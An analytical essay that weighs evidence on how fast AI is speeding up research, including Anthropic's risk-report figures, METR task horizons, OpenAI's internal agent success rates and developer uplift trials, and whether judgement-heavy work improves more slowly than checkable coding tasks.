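Anthropic also publishes measures of how much of its work Claude does. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and systems. A securities filing in October put the share at over 90% for September and said each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

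These figures measure how much code Claude writes, but progress depends on many other things. If engineers had spent 40% of their time writing code, and that part became 45 times faster while everything else stayed the same, they would finish the same work only about 1.6 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be for experiments and tools that nobody would have built when writing code took longer, and agents may write longer code than people would.

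The share of research that Claude leads bears more directly on the question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The share doesn't show whether the work finished sooner or mattered much to the next model. Claude might lead many small investigations while people make the few decisions that determine most of the progress. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may overstate Claude's role.

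A third kind of evidence is what Anthropic says under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that its models' abilities require. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI automating research is a plausible cause.

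In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "not yet" was too definite.

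METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. Since the policy allows an expectation to trigger the threshold, the announcement is a decision about safety measures and adds no new measurement of how much Claude speeds up research.

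## Judgement and everyday work: where gains look smaller

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks. Most of the other evidence on the pace of progress has the same limit, because a program can only check a result if somebody has defined a correct result. A lot of paid work can't be checked this way, such as advising a manager on which of three projects to drop.

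### Why judgement is harder to train

RL with verifiable rewards works best when checks are quick, accurate and need little compute. Testing a repaired program usually takes minutes, but testing a research plan can take months and a lot of compute, and even a good plan may fail through bad luck. Developers can instead have people or another model choose which of two plans looks better, but those judgements are noisy.

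Suppose a judge picks the better plan with probability q, and we count +1 for each right choice and −1 for each wrong one. The average is 2q − 1. For that average to be twice its standard error, the number of judgements has to be about

n = 16q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

To average out random errors, a judge who is right 75% of the time has to make about 12 judgements, and one who is right 60% of the time about 96. Extra judgements don't help with errors that all the judges share. If they all overrate confident plans, training on their judgements will make the model's plans more confident.

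We might therefore expect judgement to improve more slowly than coding, though skills can carry over from one kind of work to another. A model that has learned to check its steps in mathematics may also check them in a legal argument, even if nobody rewarded it for that.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR included two tasks that depend on judgement in its update of 20 November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

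Those statements are hard to reconcile, and Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar was or how many designs the staff scored. Perhaps a design could be passable without being one METR would use. If so, models improved noticeably over the year but still produced nothing of practical value to METR. We can't calculate a rate of improvement because we don't know how far apart the two verdicts are.

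In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It was one of five tasks that METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 in September. METR very probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026).

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how the test works. LMCA has 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1, for overall quality, centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight and whether it sticks to a single issue. The model reads the position, the critique and a short version of the rating instructions, then gives its own seven scores. If the critique is reasonably clear, the model's penalty is

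0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

where Δ is the difference between the model's score and the rater's. If the rater gave clarity less than 0.5, only overall quality and clarity count, half each.

Suppose a critique attacks a side issue very effectively. The rater gives it 0.2 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 0.3 overall. The model gives it 0.7 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 0.7 overall. If the other scores match, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (0.63 − 0.18) = 0.29. The model rated the attack's strength correctly but lost points for overrating how much the attack mattered.

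A penalty of zero would mean complete agreement with the reference rater, who could be wrong. Two good philosophers would also disagree on some critiques. The comparison with people therefore gives a more realistic target than zero.

In June, METR had noticed a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about what information to prioritise on an open-ended research task. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model faster. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was not certain.

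### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR's two tasks cover a narrow range of judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at the work the company's own researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help. The last two rows below, which are not OpenAI's figures, come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two success rates, treating the tasks in the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

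| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours for a person | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These success rates are far below what METR's horizon of about a working week would suggest, but they rose quickly. In seven months, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. The long-run trend on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, is 2.8-fold growth over the same length of time. The factors that make OpenAI's internal work harder didn't obviously slow the gains.

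The fitted horizons are more mixed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figure lies well outside the range they cover, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. By contrast, METR describes the 50% and 80% trends on its own tasks as very similar.

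The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who see an agent improve will probably give it harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. But they may learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate the progress.

OpenAI's figures by type of work don't fit a simple split between checkable and open-ended tasks, because agents often failed at work that is easy to check. They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs trained models for users. A program can check much of that code by measuring its speed and comparing its output. The inference and serving tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

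Low spending probably isn't the main problem either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, though these are the heaviest users.

In September, in a post with the same main title, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, since a system can do some three-day tasks while failing most half-day ones, but a human intern with that record would probably not be considered reliable.

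### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam used this kind of data to criticize METR's chart. Naam estimated a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks from its score on Epoch's index, then divided that estimate by the 80% horizon on a company's internal tasks. The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, whose figures Naam took from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's is fairly close to the 16 minutes from the fitted curve. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the factors of 33 and 41 compare them with benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours. The factors of 133 and 177 instead compare the estimate for the best models with results from whichever models the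 companies had measured.

The factors of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparisons because each uses two horizons for the same model, though those horizons still differ in several ways.

The benchmark horizon is an extrapolation. METR's older suite could not measure the strongest models well, so Naam converted an index of many benchmarks into hours. Any error in that conversion directly affects the ratio.

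METR and OpenAI may base their task lengths on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while EconoTimes describes OpenAI's bands as estimates of human effort. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced staff, a job that takes METR's newcomer an hour might count as a 20-minute job at OpenAI. That alone would make the internal horizon three times shorter for the same agent.

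The definition of success differs too. On METR's tasks, a program checks whether the result is right. OpenAI counts tasks completed without human intervention, so an agent that stops to ask a sensible question may fail a task it would otherwise have done well. But automatic checks are often too generous. Maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench changes that had passed the tests.

Some internal tasks may also be impossible, for instance because the data a researcher asked for doesn't exist, an objection Naam's essay discusses. If nobody could have done 10% of OpenAI's tasks, the fitted 80% horizon on the remaining ones would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. An 80% success rate allows few failures, so even a few impossible tasks matter more than they would at 50%.

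Finally, taking 33 times as long doesn't make a task 33 times as difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than its 2-minute ones. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, going from 12 minutes to 30, which accounts for a factor of 2.5, would take little extra ability.

The gap remains even so. At 50% success, where impossible tasks matter less, the horizon METR measured for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is still roughly 18 times OpenAI's fitted horizon of about 2.2 hours, though OpenAI's agents may have run on other models. Naam is right that readers shouldn't use METR's horizons to predict how long an agent can work on an ordinary job. The exact ratio is much less certain, and it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

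Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The fitted curve supports this at 80% but not clearly at 50%. Four months is also a short period, and the growth in the extrapolations was assumed.

### Trials with experienced developers

An AI agent that needs correcting can still help a person finish a task sooner, or slow them down if the corrections take too long. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

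In a result summarised in *Task-Completion Time Horizons as Core AI Capability Metric*, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so a two-hour job would have taken about 2 hours 23 minutes. Before starting, they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This gap is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which researchers estimate their own gains.

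The trial measured developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, so it was not strong evidence about beginners, unfamiliar projects or later tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the follow-up suggests that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR also concluded that the study design had become unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work.

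Keeping tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial makes AI look less useful than it is. For example, if ten tasks each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them, the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the time for the remaining seven tasks falls from 14 hours to 12, a measured saving of only 14%.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time for a single task hard to interpret. A developer might start two tasks together, switch between them and finish both after two and a half hours, when each would have taken two hours without AI. Timed separately, each task took longer with AI, even though the developer did four hours' work in two and a half.

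METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot whose design avoids both problems. Participants all tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. It counted only active working time, up to eight hours. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

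Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 in June, so that is a large gain for four months. But the result can be scored by timing it, which makes the task another example of checkable work. The comparison is also between two models, and doesn't show how either compares with no AI. Together, the trials are good evidence that help with programming improved quickly after early 2025, but they don't measure whether developers now choose better features to build.

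### Easy questions, asked more than once

Part of the trouble with everyday work may have little to do with judgement. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on one try, and someone then asks it each question five times.

A model that gets 97% of questions right on a single try will get 97% right on all five tries if it always fails the same questions, but only 86% if its mistakes fall at random.

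Scattered mistakes can be tolerable in a chat, where the user sees each answer, but they are a problem for an agent that has to read hundreds of screens or documents correctly. They may also partly explain why OpenAI's agents improved at long tasks while their fitted 80% horizon stayed the same. Since these mistakes can occur on questions with clear answers, they don't indicate a special weakness in open-ended work.

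### A lasting gap or a lag

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, describes a common argument for a lasting gap. If AI improves only at tasks that are easy to check, it may become superhuman in a few narrow fields while judgement, taste and creativity still limit research and everyday work. On this view, we can't use further gains in coding and mathematics to predict when a model could run a research programme. According to Newsroom America, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' poor results on open-ended tasks. Those results alone don't show whether the gap will last.

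Todd replies that the argument conflates being worse at a task with improving slowly at it, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods should still work on the hard-to-check ones but take longer. Models also carry over some of what they learn from checkable tasks.

The formula for noisy judges supports part of this argument. A developer can still learn from a judge who is right 60% of the time, but doing so is expensive. Errors that judges share are a bigger obstacle, because paying for more of the same judgements doesn't remove them.

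Naam's ratios and Todd's lag can describe the same gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and a factor of 41 is slightly more. If horizons double every 3.6 to 4.3 months, the internal horizons are 18 to 23 months behind the benchmark ones. A lag of about two years sounds like something a company can plan for, whereas a horizon 33 times shorter sounds hopeless to someone expecting an agent to do a day's work unaided. The two readings differ only about the future, because the ratio stays the same if the lag is steady but grows if the gap is lasting.

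Todd's best evidence of a trend in judgement comes from LMCA. Scores have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. LMCA makes judgement of philosophical arguments partly checkable by comparing every answer with a person's scores. A developer could train on scores like these, but nobody has a similar answer key for open research questions.

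Todd also cites a test of research taste in which models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as fine-tuning for a particular task. A model with better taste needs less compute to get the same result. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026, about the same time as Anthropic's other gains. The test is more relevant to AI research than philosophy is, but someone has already chosen the goal and how to measure it. METR's evaluation-design task leaves more of those choices to the model, and the model's designs were still of no use to METR's staff.

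The evidence from other jobs is more mixed. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 about 16% in November, though the two results appear to come from different versions of the benchmark. In a side-by-side comparison, people's ratings of models' creative writing rose fairly steadily. Todd also notes that books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI now account for about 10% of revenue. These sales are only weak evidence that the books are getting better.

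Even Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. No published comparison establishes how much more slowly. METR's two tasks and Naam's ratios mostly show lower ability rather than slower improvement. OpenAI's success rates show lower ability but fast improvement. The best sign of slower improvement is OpenAI's 80% horizon, which concerns dependability more than judgement. The smaller gains on WeirdML after 2024 also hint at slower improvement, but a program scores that test.

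Todd expects researchers to find more efficient learning algorithms, perhaps within a year, and thinks finding them is itself a checkable task. A program can check whether a new algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. But choosing which of a thousand possible algorithms deserves an expensive trial still takes judgement, unless experiments become cheap enough to try them all. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
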